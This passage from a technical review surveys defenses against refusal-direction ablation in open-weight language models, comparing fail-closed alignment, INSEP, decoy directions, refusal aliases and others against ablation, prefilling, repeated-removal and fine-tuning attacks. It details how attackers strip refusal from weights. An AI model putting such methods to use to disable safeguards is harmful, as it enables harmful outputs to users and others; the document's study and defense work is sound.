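Estimating directions again on the trained model can reveal some that were never ablated during training. Coalson and Hong computed a difference-in-means direction and an optimized direction for each defended model and ablated them separately.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, against fail-closed alignment, DeepRefusal and three defenses that don't ablate a direction. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening. Continuous adversarial training disturbs the token embeddings, while latent adversarial training disturbs the activations inside the network. The average covers both estimators and four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B).

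| Defense | Llama 3 8B, difference in means | Llama 3 8B, optimized direction | Average over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 93.0 | 75.4 |
| Augmented refusal training | 2.0 | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.0 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0 | 37.5 | 11.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 |

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate by a clear margin. On Llama 3 8B, however, ablating the single new optimized direction succeeded on 17 percent of requests, slightly more than with continuous adversarial training or augmented refusal training. Ablating the ten training directions together succeeded on only 1 percent. One would expect this gap if the last rounds of training left the model with a refusal mechanism that the training never ablated, and the new search partly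 found it.

The strong results for defenses that never ablate a direction are harder to interpret, because they could mean that other kinds of training also make refusal redundant or that the estimated directions were poor. In the DeepRefusal study, augmented refusal training gave Llama 3 8B almost no protection, with an attack success rate of 77.7 percent under a fresh difference-in-means direction. Coalson and Hong measured 2.0 percent for the same kind of defense on the same model. Results for DeepRefusal itself also conflict: Xie and colleagues found that it worked almost perfectly on Llama 3 8B and poorly on Llama 2 7B, while Coalson and Hong found the reverse.

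The two groups used different training data, prompts and ways of choosing the direction, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. One failed ablation isn't enough to establish redundancy.

Coalson and Hong report no experiments with an adaptive attacker who repeats the removal on the finished model. They ablated each fresh direction by itself and didn't search for another one afterwards. An attacker could follow their training procedure without the retraining step by finding a direction, ablating it, searching the ablated model for the next, and ablating both. This favors the attacker, because the model couldn't adapt between searches, whereas during training it learned to refuse without the earlier directions before each new search. But if the remaining refusal mechanism really is nonlinear, further searches might find little to remove.

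### Harmless requests and prefilled answers

A model can resist every attack by refusing everything, so defenses also need to be tested on harmless requests. Coalson and Hong measured compliance on 50 XSTest prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions. Fail-closed models complied with an average of 88.5 percent across both sets and five models (the four above and Qwen2.5 14B), compared with 70.5 to 77.8 percent for the other defenses and about 95 percent for the original models. Nearly all of the loss was on XSTest, where average compliance fell from 92.4 to 79.6 percent. Llama 2 7B did worst, dropping from 72 to 46 percent, while Llama 3 8B fell only from 98 to 92 percent.

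With that tradeoff, fail-closed alignment reduced the average attack success rate over six jailbreaks to 1.6 percent. The other defenses ranged from 2.1 to 11.1 percent. Latent adversarial training had the lowest rate among them, and its difference from fail-closed alignment was not statistically significant. The main advantage of fail-closed models over latent adversarial training is therefore that they remain more helpful.

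These compliance rates were measured without ablation, and models might behave differently under attack. Fail-closed alignment and ReFAT ablate directions only on harmful requests, so in training a missing direction always comes with a refusal. A model could learn to refuse every request when the directions are missing. It would then withstand the attack, which might satisfy a defender, but this would not show that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. DeepRefusal's training also ablates the direction on harmless examples, which discourages this shortcut. Checking for it in fail-closed models would require counting how often they refuse harmless requests after ablation, which Coalson and Hong don't report.

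Prefilling exposes a more definite weakness. Coalson and Hong started each answer with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant response and let the model continue. Fail-closed training lowered the average attack success rate over the five models from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. After training, the rate was at most 5.5 percent in both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B. But the fail-closed Llama 3 8B, which had continued to refuse with ten directions ablated, gave harmful answers to between 83.5 and 87.5 percent of requests, depending on the length of the opening.

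The likely reason is that fail-closed training contains no examples of a refusal after a harmful opening. DeepRefusal does include such examples, and Xie and colleagues tested their effect on Llama 3 8B. Including them cut the success rate of prefilling from 83.7 percent to 0.4 percent. Even without them, ablating a fresh direction succeeded on none of the requests. A model can therefore keep refusing after a direction is ablated while its refusal still depends on the first few words of the answer. Both groups tested ablation and prefilling separately, but an attacker who has the weights can use them together.

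### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations without choosing a direction in advance. For each harmful request, a search looks for the small disturbance δ that does the most damage, and the model then learns to refuse in spite of it. In the targeted version described by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the search makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible:

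δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimizes −log P(harmful answer | h + δ)

Training then changes the weights to reduce −log P(refusal | h + δ*). The bound ε limits the length of the disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, at the token positions of the request. Combining this with disturbances of the embeddings reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 3 8B from 48.8 to 6.8 percent. With the search, training took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, and the model scored 2.5 points lower on a test of general knowledge.

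The method is much less effective against direction ablation. On Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45.0 percent after ablation, and Xie and colleagues measured 91.0 percent with a direction estimated on the trained model. But the method withstood ablation in Gemma 2 9B, where ablating either of Coalson and Hong's directions succeeded on at most 0.5 percent of requests.

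Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied an earlier, untargeted version of the method to Llama 2 7B and examined how it changed the refusal signal. Refusal became more concentrated, although they had expected the training to spread it over more directions. In the differences between activations on paired harmful and harmless requests, the two most important directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54 percent in the original model and 49 percent after adversarial training on the embeddings.

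They then ablated each model's own refusal direction. The model with latent adversarial training still refused 16.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20.4 percent for the original model and 38.1 percent for the model with embedding training. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. But ablating the direction from the model with latent adversarial training reduced refusals the most in the other two models, which suggests that the training had made refusal easier to isolate.

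The bound on δ may explain this. Suppose that refusal depends on a projection of 2 along r, and that the disturbance can reduce this projection by at most 1.5. Training can preserve refusal by raising the projection to 5, without adding a second direction. Ablation has no such bound and removes the whole projection, whether it is 2 or 5.

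## Making the direction hard to estimate, and how the defenses compare

A defender can also leave refusal as it is and make its direction harder for the attacker to estimate. Direction ablation removes only the component along the estimated direction, so a poor estimate removes little of the refusal signal. Suppose the signal is 2r, where r is a unit vector, and the attacker ablates a different unit vector, e. If the cosine similarity between e and r is c, the projection on r falls from 2 to 2(1 − c²). An estimate with c = 0.9 removes 81 percent of the signal, while one with c = 0.2 removes only 4 percent.

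A defense can make the refusal direction hard to estimate without needing a second copy of the behavior. INSEP shrinks the difference the attacker measures, refusal aliases replace the signal with random substitutes, and decoy directions add a stronger signal unrelated to refusal.

### INSEP

INSEP (from "inseparability") is a training method by Brugere and colleagues. It makes activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction. If p is the projection of an activation on that direction, the method tries to reduce the ratio

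separability = (mean p on harmful − mean p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

In the first toy model, the average projections were 6.4 and 1.4. With a variance of 0.5 in each class, the separability is 25 / 1 = 25. Narrowing the gap to 0.5 and raising both variances to 1 would lower it to 0.125. Shrinking all activations by the same factor would not change the separability, because the numerator and denominator would shrink equally.

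The easiest way to make the classes overlap would be to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which would destroy refusal as well. The training loss therefore has three more terms. With the default weights, it is

L = 4 d/d₀ + 4R + 2C + 2P

Here d is the separability at the most separable layer, and d₀ is its value before training. R keeps the original model's refusals of harmful requests likely, and C keeps its answers to harmless requests likely. P trains the model to refuse even when its answer begins by agreeing to help. The method recomputes the direction at every step and picks, from 128 random prompts per class, the 64 that are easiest to tell apart.

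Brugere and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time on Qwen2.5 7B. They used a classifier to score harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with a forbidden request. After difference-in-means ablation, the undefended model scored 0.801 and the model trained with the full method scored 0.052. Without the separability term, and with prompts picked at random, the score was 0.430. So about half of the improvement under this attack came from the other three terms, which preserve the model's behavior and teach it to refuse after a bad start.

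The separability term worked as designed. In Llama 3.2 1B, a random harmful prompt originally had a larger projection on the estimated direction than a random harmless one 99.7 percent of the time. The term reduced this to 48.8 percent, about chance. But a linear classifier that accounted for the spread of the activations found another direction, along which harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones 99.9 percent of the time.

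Ablating that second direction didn't remove refusal either. The harm score was 0.036 in the defended model, compared with 0.395 in the undefended one. Brugere and colleagues point out that the same direction separates the classes at the first layer of the untrained model, before any processing related to refusal. They conclude that the direction tracks the prompt's content rather than the decision to refuse.

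INSEP isn't designed to create redundancy. Its training never ablates anything, so the model never has to refuse with a direction missing. The researchers infer that after training, refusal depends on some structure that ablating the estimated direction can't remove, but they don't identify it. The structure could involve several directions or a nonlinear mechanism.

Some of the signal may also survive at other token positions, because INSEP trains only on the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose among the last five positions, the worst-case harm score in Llama 3.2 1B was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered the defended model's score to 0.133. Part of the original protection therefore depends on the attacker estimating the direction from the last token.

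### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights directly, without further training. If a component writes the vector w, the simplest version of the edit turns it into

w' = w − r(r·w) + a(r·w)

where a is a random vector, the alias. The first two terms are ordinary direction ablation. The third puts the deleted amount back along a. In the toy model, the MLP layer writes (1, 4, 3), which has a projection of 3.8 on r. With a = (0, 0, 1), the edited layer writes (−1.28, 0.96, 6.8).

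Later components were trained to respond to r and wouldn't respond to the alias, so the method also edits the matrices that read from the residual stream. The edited matrices respond to the altered stream much as they did to the original. This correction is approximate, and some of the substitute signal leaks into unrelated computations.

The method moves the refusal signal but does not add a second copy of it. Harmful requests produce the alias and harmless ones don't, so a new estimate could find it. If each edited matrix has its own alias, the signal differs from layer to layer and is harder to capture with one direction. Truong acknowledges that the method makes refusal harder to locate but not stronger.

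The evidence is thin. Truong estimated the direction again on each defended model and measured a refusal score, with higher values meaning more refusal:

| Model | Undefended, before ablation | Undefended, after | With aliases, before ablation | With aliases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | 7.20 | −1.31 |

Even the undefended Llama model kept more than half of its score after the attack, although Coalson and Hong got harmful answers to 92 percent of requests by ablating a direction from Llama 3 8B. Either this attack was weak or the score is a poor measure of compliance. In Gemma, the aliases prevented most of the drop, but they also cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.2 to 33.6 percent.

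### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal alone and add a decoy. They repurpose a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the residual stream. Each of these neurons reads the projection a of its input on the refusal direction and writes

s β a² σ(βa) u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, s and β control the strength, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The output is small when a is strongly negative and grows roughly with the square of a when it is positive, so harmful requests trigger a much larger decoy. An optimizer then adjusts u until a simulated ablation changes the model's output as little as possible. The whole procedure takes about two minutes on one GPU.

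The overlap between a single estimated direction and r is |r·d| / ‖d‖, where d is the difference between the class averages. A decoy lowers this overlap by making d longer without changing its projection on r. Suppose an early layer writes 10u on harmful requests and a later layer adds the refusal signal, 2r. An attacker who estimates a direction at each layer finds u at the early layer and (2r + 10u)/√104 at the later one. Ablating the first direction removes the decoy. The later layer then adds 2r, and ablating the second direction removes only about 4 percent of it.

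The order matters here because if the decoy and the refusal signal were both still in the stream, their sum would lie exactly along the second estimate, and the ablation would remove all of it. A small overlap between the estimate and r therefore doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. This fits Muhamed and colleagues' finding that the decoys work best upstream of the layers that produce refusal, at least in models where a few layers produce most of it.

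On Llama 3 8B, the decoys cut the average attack success rate under standard ablation from 85.1 to 1.8 percent. Across six model families, the rate stayed at or below 8 percent. Decoys in random perpendicular directions helped little, leaving the rate at 72.3 percent, so the optimization is essential.

An adaptive attacker succeeds much more often. Muhamed and colleagues let the attacker estimate and remove directions up to eight times on the defended Llama 3 8B, with all earlier removals still in place. The attacker's highest success rate in any round was 65 percent against the decoys, 60 percent against ReFAT and 75 percent against Representation Rerouting, which trains a model to divert its activations on harmful content away from their usual values. Even against the best defense tested, it was 58 percent. The evaluations of fail-closed alignment, DeepRefusal and extended refusal did not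 include this kind of repeated removal.

The decoys can't produce a refusal, so they don't make refusal redundant. Using several decoys guards against attackers who remove several directions at once, but spreading a fixed total strength B evenly over k decoys leaves each with only B/√k. With one group of decoy neurons, attack success was 10 percent when the attacker removed one direction and 5 percent when the attacker removed 16. With four groups, it was 27 percent for one direction and 2 percent for 16. Another test in the same paper found 39 percent success, rather than 5, with one group and 16 directions removed, so the benefit of extra groups is hard to determine.

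Muhamed and colleagues also tried a method closer to redundancy, which they called "refusal scattering". They spread the refusal direction over eight random perpendicular directions, hoping that ablating one would remove only a fraction of the signal. They dropped the method after it did poorly in early tests. One possible reason is that when signals always appear together, ablating their combined direction can remove them all, as in the earlier toy model.

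Decoys and aliases also depend on the attacker not having the original weights. Anyone who has them can ignore the defended version, so neither method can protect a model whose original weights are already available for download.

### A benchmark of seven defenses

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four were discussed above (refusal aliases, ReFAT, latent adversarial training and Representation Rerouting). The other two are ART (abliteration-resistant tuning), which also trains a model to refuse after the ablation of an estimated direction, and Booster, which is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. They trained each defense three times on each model it could run on, then applied five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth is prefilling.

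The composite score multiplies three numbers:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the original model)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The composite uses the lowest of the three quality measures, so good grammar can't make up for useless answers. For INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm was 0.075, the lowest quality measure was 0.936 and the model lost no general knowledge, so the composite was 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87.

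The table gives averages over the models. The third column uses only the most harmful attack on each model instead of averaging over all five attacks.

| Defense | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
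| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

INSEP had the highest average-attack composite on every model. Its weakest result was on Mistral 7B, where it scored 0.629 and ART was close behind at 0.614. When only the worst attack was counted, Representation Rerouting scored higher than INSEP on that model, 0.581 to 0.559.

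The results for some defenses depend heavily on the choice of attack. Latent adversarial training had an average harm score of 0.043 under one weight edit and 0.506 under another. A study that used only the first edit would have ranked latent adversarial training above INSEP, which scored 0.104 under that edit.

### How a broken model can look safe

Gibberish lowers the harm score, just as it could inflate the refusal rates for extended refusals. On Gemma 2 2B, the model with refusal aliases had an average harm score of 0.007, compared with 0.060 for INSEP. However, only 19 percent of its answers were coherent, only 17 percent addressed the question, and its general knowledge score had fallen by about half. Its composite score was 0.083, compared with 0.850 for INSEP, although it would rank well ahead on harm alone.

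On six of the eight models, some defense had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each time the model was damaged or refused too much. When Brugere and colleagues removed INSEP's term for preserving answers to harmless requests, average harm on Qwen2.5 7B also fell, from 0.056 to 0.031, but coherence fell from 1.0 to 0.587 and the composite from 0.878 to 0.486.

Evasive answers are harder to classify. With ART, Llama 3.2 1B gave at least 163 non-answers to 500 harmful prompts, such as saying that it didn't understand the request but was happy to help. A search for stock refusal phrases would count these as compliance. The researchers followed up on all 163, asking the model to continue or repeating the request, and got no harmful content. In 159 cases the model gave the same non-answer again. The model also gave non-answers to some harmless questions.

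The composite solves only part of the problem. Its quality measures seem to describe the defended models before an attack, since the undefended models still refuse some harmless requests. If so, a defended model that works well until an attack breaks it would score well on both quality and harm.

### Limits of the comparison

The developers of the winning method, INSEP, also created the benchmark and chose the score. The attacks include prefilling, which only INSEP and ART train against, but this has little effect on the ranking. Without prefilling, INSEP still leads by 0.789 to 0.540.

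Tuning matters more. Brugere and colleagues searched through 100 configurations each of INSEP and four rivals on Qwen2.5 7B. The search raised the best result for Representation Rerouting from 0.459 to 0.763 and for refusal aliases from 0.416 to 0.743. INSEP's three selected configurations scored 0.949, 0.832 and 0.811. Comparing the methods at their default settings therefore exaggerates INSEP's lead, though it remained ahead after tuning. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

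The attackers' prompts came largely from the same public collections as INSEP's training prompts. In a separate check on Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers estimated the direction from an unrelated collection, and the harm score was still only 0.033. INSEP made little difference when the same model was fine-tuned on harmful examples. After 100 steps, the model scored 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defense.

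The benchmark's main limit for judging redundancy is that it omits DeepRefusal, extended refusal, fail-closed alignment and decoy directions (which appeared after the tests were complete). ReFAT and ART do ablate refusal during training, but neither trains the model to refuse with a growing set of directions missing, as fail-closed alignment does. The results therefore can't show whether making the direction hard to estimate works better than adding redundancy.

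Brugere and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who optimizes a direction on the defended model. INSEP targets averages of activations, so such an attacker might get around it. On Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Llama 3 8B, for example, only the optimized direction had any success.

### ReFAT's conflicting results

ReFAT did worse than no defense in the benchmark. Its average harm under difference-in-means ablation was 0.643, compared with 0.455 for the undefended models, which suggests that the extra training had weakened refusal. Yu and colleagues had reported large improvements, including a drop to 21.1 percent attack success in Mistral 7B, but Coalson and Hong couldn't reproduce the results reliably. Brugere and colleagues found no public code, so they rebuilt the method from the paper.

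Muhamed and colleagues got mixed results. For Llama 3 8B, they used a publicly released ReFAT model instead of training their own. Standard ablation succeeded on only 4.4 percent of requests, which supports the original claim. But the model complied with 60.4 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 94.8 percent. An automated weight-editing tool also raised attack success to 85.3 percent, close to the undefended model's 88.7 percent.

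Muhamed and colleagues then trained ReFAT themselves on five other models, trying three to five settings for each defense. Attack success under standard ablation was 0.0 percent in Yi 1.5 9B, 7.4 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 8.4 percent in Qwen3 8B, but 52.9 percent in GLM-4 9B and 57.6 percent in Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B allows the clearest comparison because all three groups tested a version of it. Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.588 on it, down only slightly from 0.720. Neither this score nor the 57.6 percent was close to the 21.1 percent originally reported for ReFAT, though the prompts and judges differed.

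Poor tuning is unlikely to fully explain ReFAT's low rank, since the search over 100 configurations raised its composite score on Qwen2.5 7B only from 0.291 to 0.398, still below the undefended model. The released Llama model suggests that the method can work against the attack it was trained on, but the published description doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce that result reliably. ReFAT's low rank is weaker evidence against ablation during training in general, since ART uses the same basic idea and scored above the undefended versions of six of the eight models.

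## Whether a linearly readable behavior can always be removed

Defenses that copy a behavior and defenses that hide it face the same general objection:

1. If a linear classifier can read a behavior from a model's activations, an attacker can find the direction that the classifier uses.
2. An attacker can project out any direction they have found.
3. Once every such direction is gone, the behavior is gone too.

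If a linearly readable behavior can always be removed, redundancy only delays an attacker, who can keep finding directions and projecting them out until no copy is left. Projecting out a known direction is simple algebra. It is less certain that the attacker will find the right direction, or that removing the information a classifier uses to detect the behavior will also remove the behavior.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, w·h + c, and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its weights w form a direction, so some direction is always easy to find, but it may be meaningless. Brugere and colleagues point out that when activations have more dimensions than there are prompts, some direction separates any set of prompts perfectly. An attacker therefore has to check a direction on prompts that weren't used to find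 it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Even a direction that passes this check may not be the only readable one. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) observed that after they removed one classifier's direction, a new classifier could often recover the same information from what was left. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the label, ablates the direction of its weights, and repeats this on the result until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. Each ablation projects the activations into the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors perpendicular to its weights. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a later removal can't bring an earlier direction back.

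Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, which represent each word by one fixed vector. They labeled 7,500 words as male-leaning and 7,500 as female-leaning by their projection on the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". A linear classifier initially told the two groups apart with 100 percent accuracy, but after 35 rounds its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, about chance. Removing ten hand-chosen directions, each the difference between a pair such as "woman" and "man", left the accuracy at 80.7 percent, compared with 54.4 percent after ten rounds with learned directions.

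A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the projected vectors 85.0 percent of the time, but another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance.

### LEACE and the condition for linear erasure

The number of rounds, here 35, is a poor count of how many copies of gender the vectors held, because a round can remove only part of a single difference. In the toy model, the class averages differ by d = (3, 4, 0). Suppose the second coordinate is very noisy, so a classifier relies only on the first and uses the direction (1, 0, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 4, 0), which the next classifier can find. Removing r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points along d, would instead make the averages equal in one step.

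*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of removing gender information from word vectors. A single projection along the difference in means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the rest of the space less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why a single projection can be enough. Let z be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The condition for erasure is

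Cov(h, z) = 0

which means that no coordinate of the activation tends to rise or fall with the label. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, then

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p) · (mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless))

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. In that case, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same output. The guarantee holds for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that researchers normally use to train classifiers. For such a loss, the average over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, the classifier might as well give both the same output.

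Ordinary difference-in-means ablation already meets this condition at the layer where the attacker estimates the direction. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets it with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two classes, its edit is

h' = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where μ is the average activation over all prompts and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assuming it has an inverse). Both methods move h along d, but by different amounts. Suppose h = (n, n + t), where n is random noise and t is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with both classes equally common. The averages differ only in the second coordinate. Direction ablation sets that coordinate to zero and loses the noise along with the signal. LEACE uses the first coordinate to work out the noise, subtracts only t, and leaves (n, n).

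To erase a concept with more than two classes, LEACE has to remove at most one fewer direction than there are classes. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from a layer of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, by removing 17 directions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 directions and still left the tags partly readable.

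Perfectly erasing the difference between two classes doesn't determine how the model will treat them afterwards, so it doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In the toy model, the average projections on r were 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, LEACE moves both averages to 3.9, while direction ablation moves both to zero. A model that refuses whenever the projection exceeds 3 would tend to refuse everything after LEACE and nothing after direction ablation.

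### Information that equal averages leave behind

The phrase "no linear classifier" overstates what equal averages guarantee. Suppose four harmful prompts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, while every harmless prompt scores 0. Both classes average zero, so the guarantee applies, yet a threshold of 0.5 correctly classifies three of the four harmful prompts and all the harmless ones. The guarantee still holds because it concerns average loss, and a convex loss penalizes the one large error enough to cancel the gain from the other three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank one class above the other after the averages are equal.

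The averages also cover the whole set of prompts, so they can hide differences within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is unreadable overall but still readable among the nurses. Belrose and colleagues saw a practical effect of this kind when they erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. A classifier that predicted people's professions had been more accurate for men in some professions and for women in others. The typical gap in accuracy fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Direction ablation leaves later layers unchanged, like the classifier before retraining, but defenses that ablate directions during training let those layers adapt, as retraining did for the classifier.

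Some information is completely invisible to averages. Suppose a model writes a signal a along r and a signal b along a perpendicular direction s, each either +1 or −1, and refuses when the two match:

| a | b | Model |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | refuses |
| −1 | −1 | refuses |
| +1 | −1 | answers |
| −1 | +1 | answers |

This is the XOR problem, a standard example of a pattern that no straight line can separate. If the four cases are equally common, a and b both average zero whether the model refuses or answers, so their covariance with the label is zero and LEACE would change nothing. A linear classifier also cannot get all four cases right. Its score is w₁a + w₂b + c, so the scores of the two refusals add up to 2c, which would have to be positive, but the scores of the two answers also add up to 2c, which would have to be negative.

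A later layer can read the pattern with two neurons that together compute |a + b|, which is 2 for the refusals and 0 for the answers. But this hides the behavior without making it redundant. Ablating r sets a to zero, so |a + b| equals 1 in all four cases and no longer distinguishes refusals from answers. An attacker could still find r by searching for directions whose removal changes the model's responses.

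Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the information in encrypted form. This is of limited help to a defender, because an attacker only needs to stop the model's own later layers from acting on the concept, and those layers must be able to decode whatever they use.

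### Readable information that the model does not use

A classifier can also succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's activations, removed the property by nullspace projection, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

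The results below come from BERT's last layer, with the words visible in the input. BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
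| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Classifiers could easily read where phrases start and end, but removing this information from BERT did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, classifier accuracy had no clear relation to how much BERT depended on a property, though six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 percent to 56.9 and 56.2 percent, so whether BERT uses this information depends on the task as well as the layer.

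The argument for removability is weakest where it assumes that a direction that reveals a behavior also controls it. An attacker who removes the readable direction may leave the behavior's cause untouched. In INSEP, for example, one direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts but didn't control refusal. Similarly, a direction that reveals deception may not control it.

### Later layers can compute the information again

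Removing information from one layer doesn't keep it out of the next. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from a single layer of BERT and trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the later classifiers were 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than normal. Edits in the second part of the network left less opportunity for recovery, and accuracy fell by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

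Recovery seems to depend on whether the later layers still have access to the relevant input. When the researchers hid the word and erased part-of-speech information at layer 2, accuracy in the later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent, close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. With the word visible, later layers could presumably recompute its part of speech. Refusal resembles the visible case, because the harmful request stays in the prompt however many directions an attacker removes.

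Later layers could recompute the deleted information along a direction other than r, where direction ablation would not remove it. Belrose and colleagues designed concept scrubbing to prevent this. It fits a LEACE edit at the first layer, applies it, and passes the edited activations to the second layer. It then fits a new edit there and continues this way through the network. Fitting all the edits on the original model might not work, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

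If an attacker also scrubbed the final normalized vector, the average logits for the next word would be the same on harmful and harmless prompts. This follows from the theorem, because the model computes its logits linearly from that vector. The model might still refuse, however. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, a model that refuses whenever the score is above 0.5 would still refuse three of the four harmful prompts. Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on part of speech rather than refusal, and they call for tests on narrower concepts.

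### The case for removability

None of these gaps means that removal must do much damage to the model's other abilities. Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the ten directions that fail-closed training found in it make up only 0.24 percent of the space. Networks can lose a much larger share. In Elazar and colleagues' control, removing 264 random directions, about a third of BERT's 768, lowered word prediction accuracy by only 4.5 points.

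How much the removal damages the model depends on what else uses the directions. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction error on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. When they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, the error stayed at 0.69. A defender who wants removal to damage the model would therefore have to tie refusal to directions that the model needs for ordinary work. If the defender adds directions that serve only refusal, an attacker has more directions to find but can delete them with little damage to the rest of the model.

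Repeated removal also works reasonably well in practice. The adaptive attack of Muhamed and colleagues resembles iterative nullspace projection but uses a difference in means instead of a classifier. Its eight rounds remove at most eight directions per layer. A backup with its own trigger, direction and reader can survive the first round, but the second round can then target it.

RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations during training, limited this attacker to a 58 percent success rate. By the eighth round, the attack had also lowered the RepBend model's score for conversation quality from 7.69 to 6.17 out of ten, and the ReFAT model's from 7.37 to 4.01. Muhamed and colleagues concede that repeated estimation "remains a challenge for all evaluated defenses", including their own. Their mathematical bound on how much of the refusal signal an attacker can capture applies only to a fixed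 estimate, because each removal changes the activations the attacker uses to make the next estimate.

Brugere and colleagues also cite an attack in which removing several directions defeated a defense that had withstood the removal of one.

An attacker can avoid searching for directions by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. Training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely, wherever the model keeps its refusal mechanism and whether or not a linear classifier can read it. A backup that switched on partway through would make the compliant answers less likely, so later training steps would work against it too. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks their defense is meant to stop. But because an attacker who holds the weights can still fine-tune the model, even complete resistance to ablation would not make a behavior permanent.

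### What is proved and what is conjecture

The proof covers only linear detection. An attacker can make the average activations of any two classes of prompts equal at a chosen layer by removing one direction, and no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. There is no proof that the behavior must also disappear, and the XOR example shows that a model can in principle act on information that is absent from the averages.

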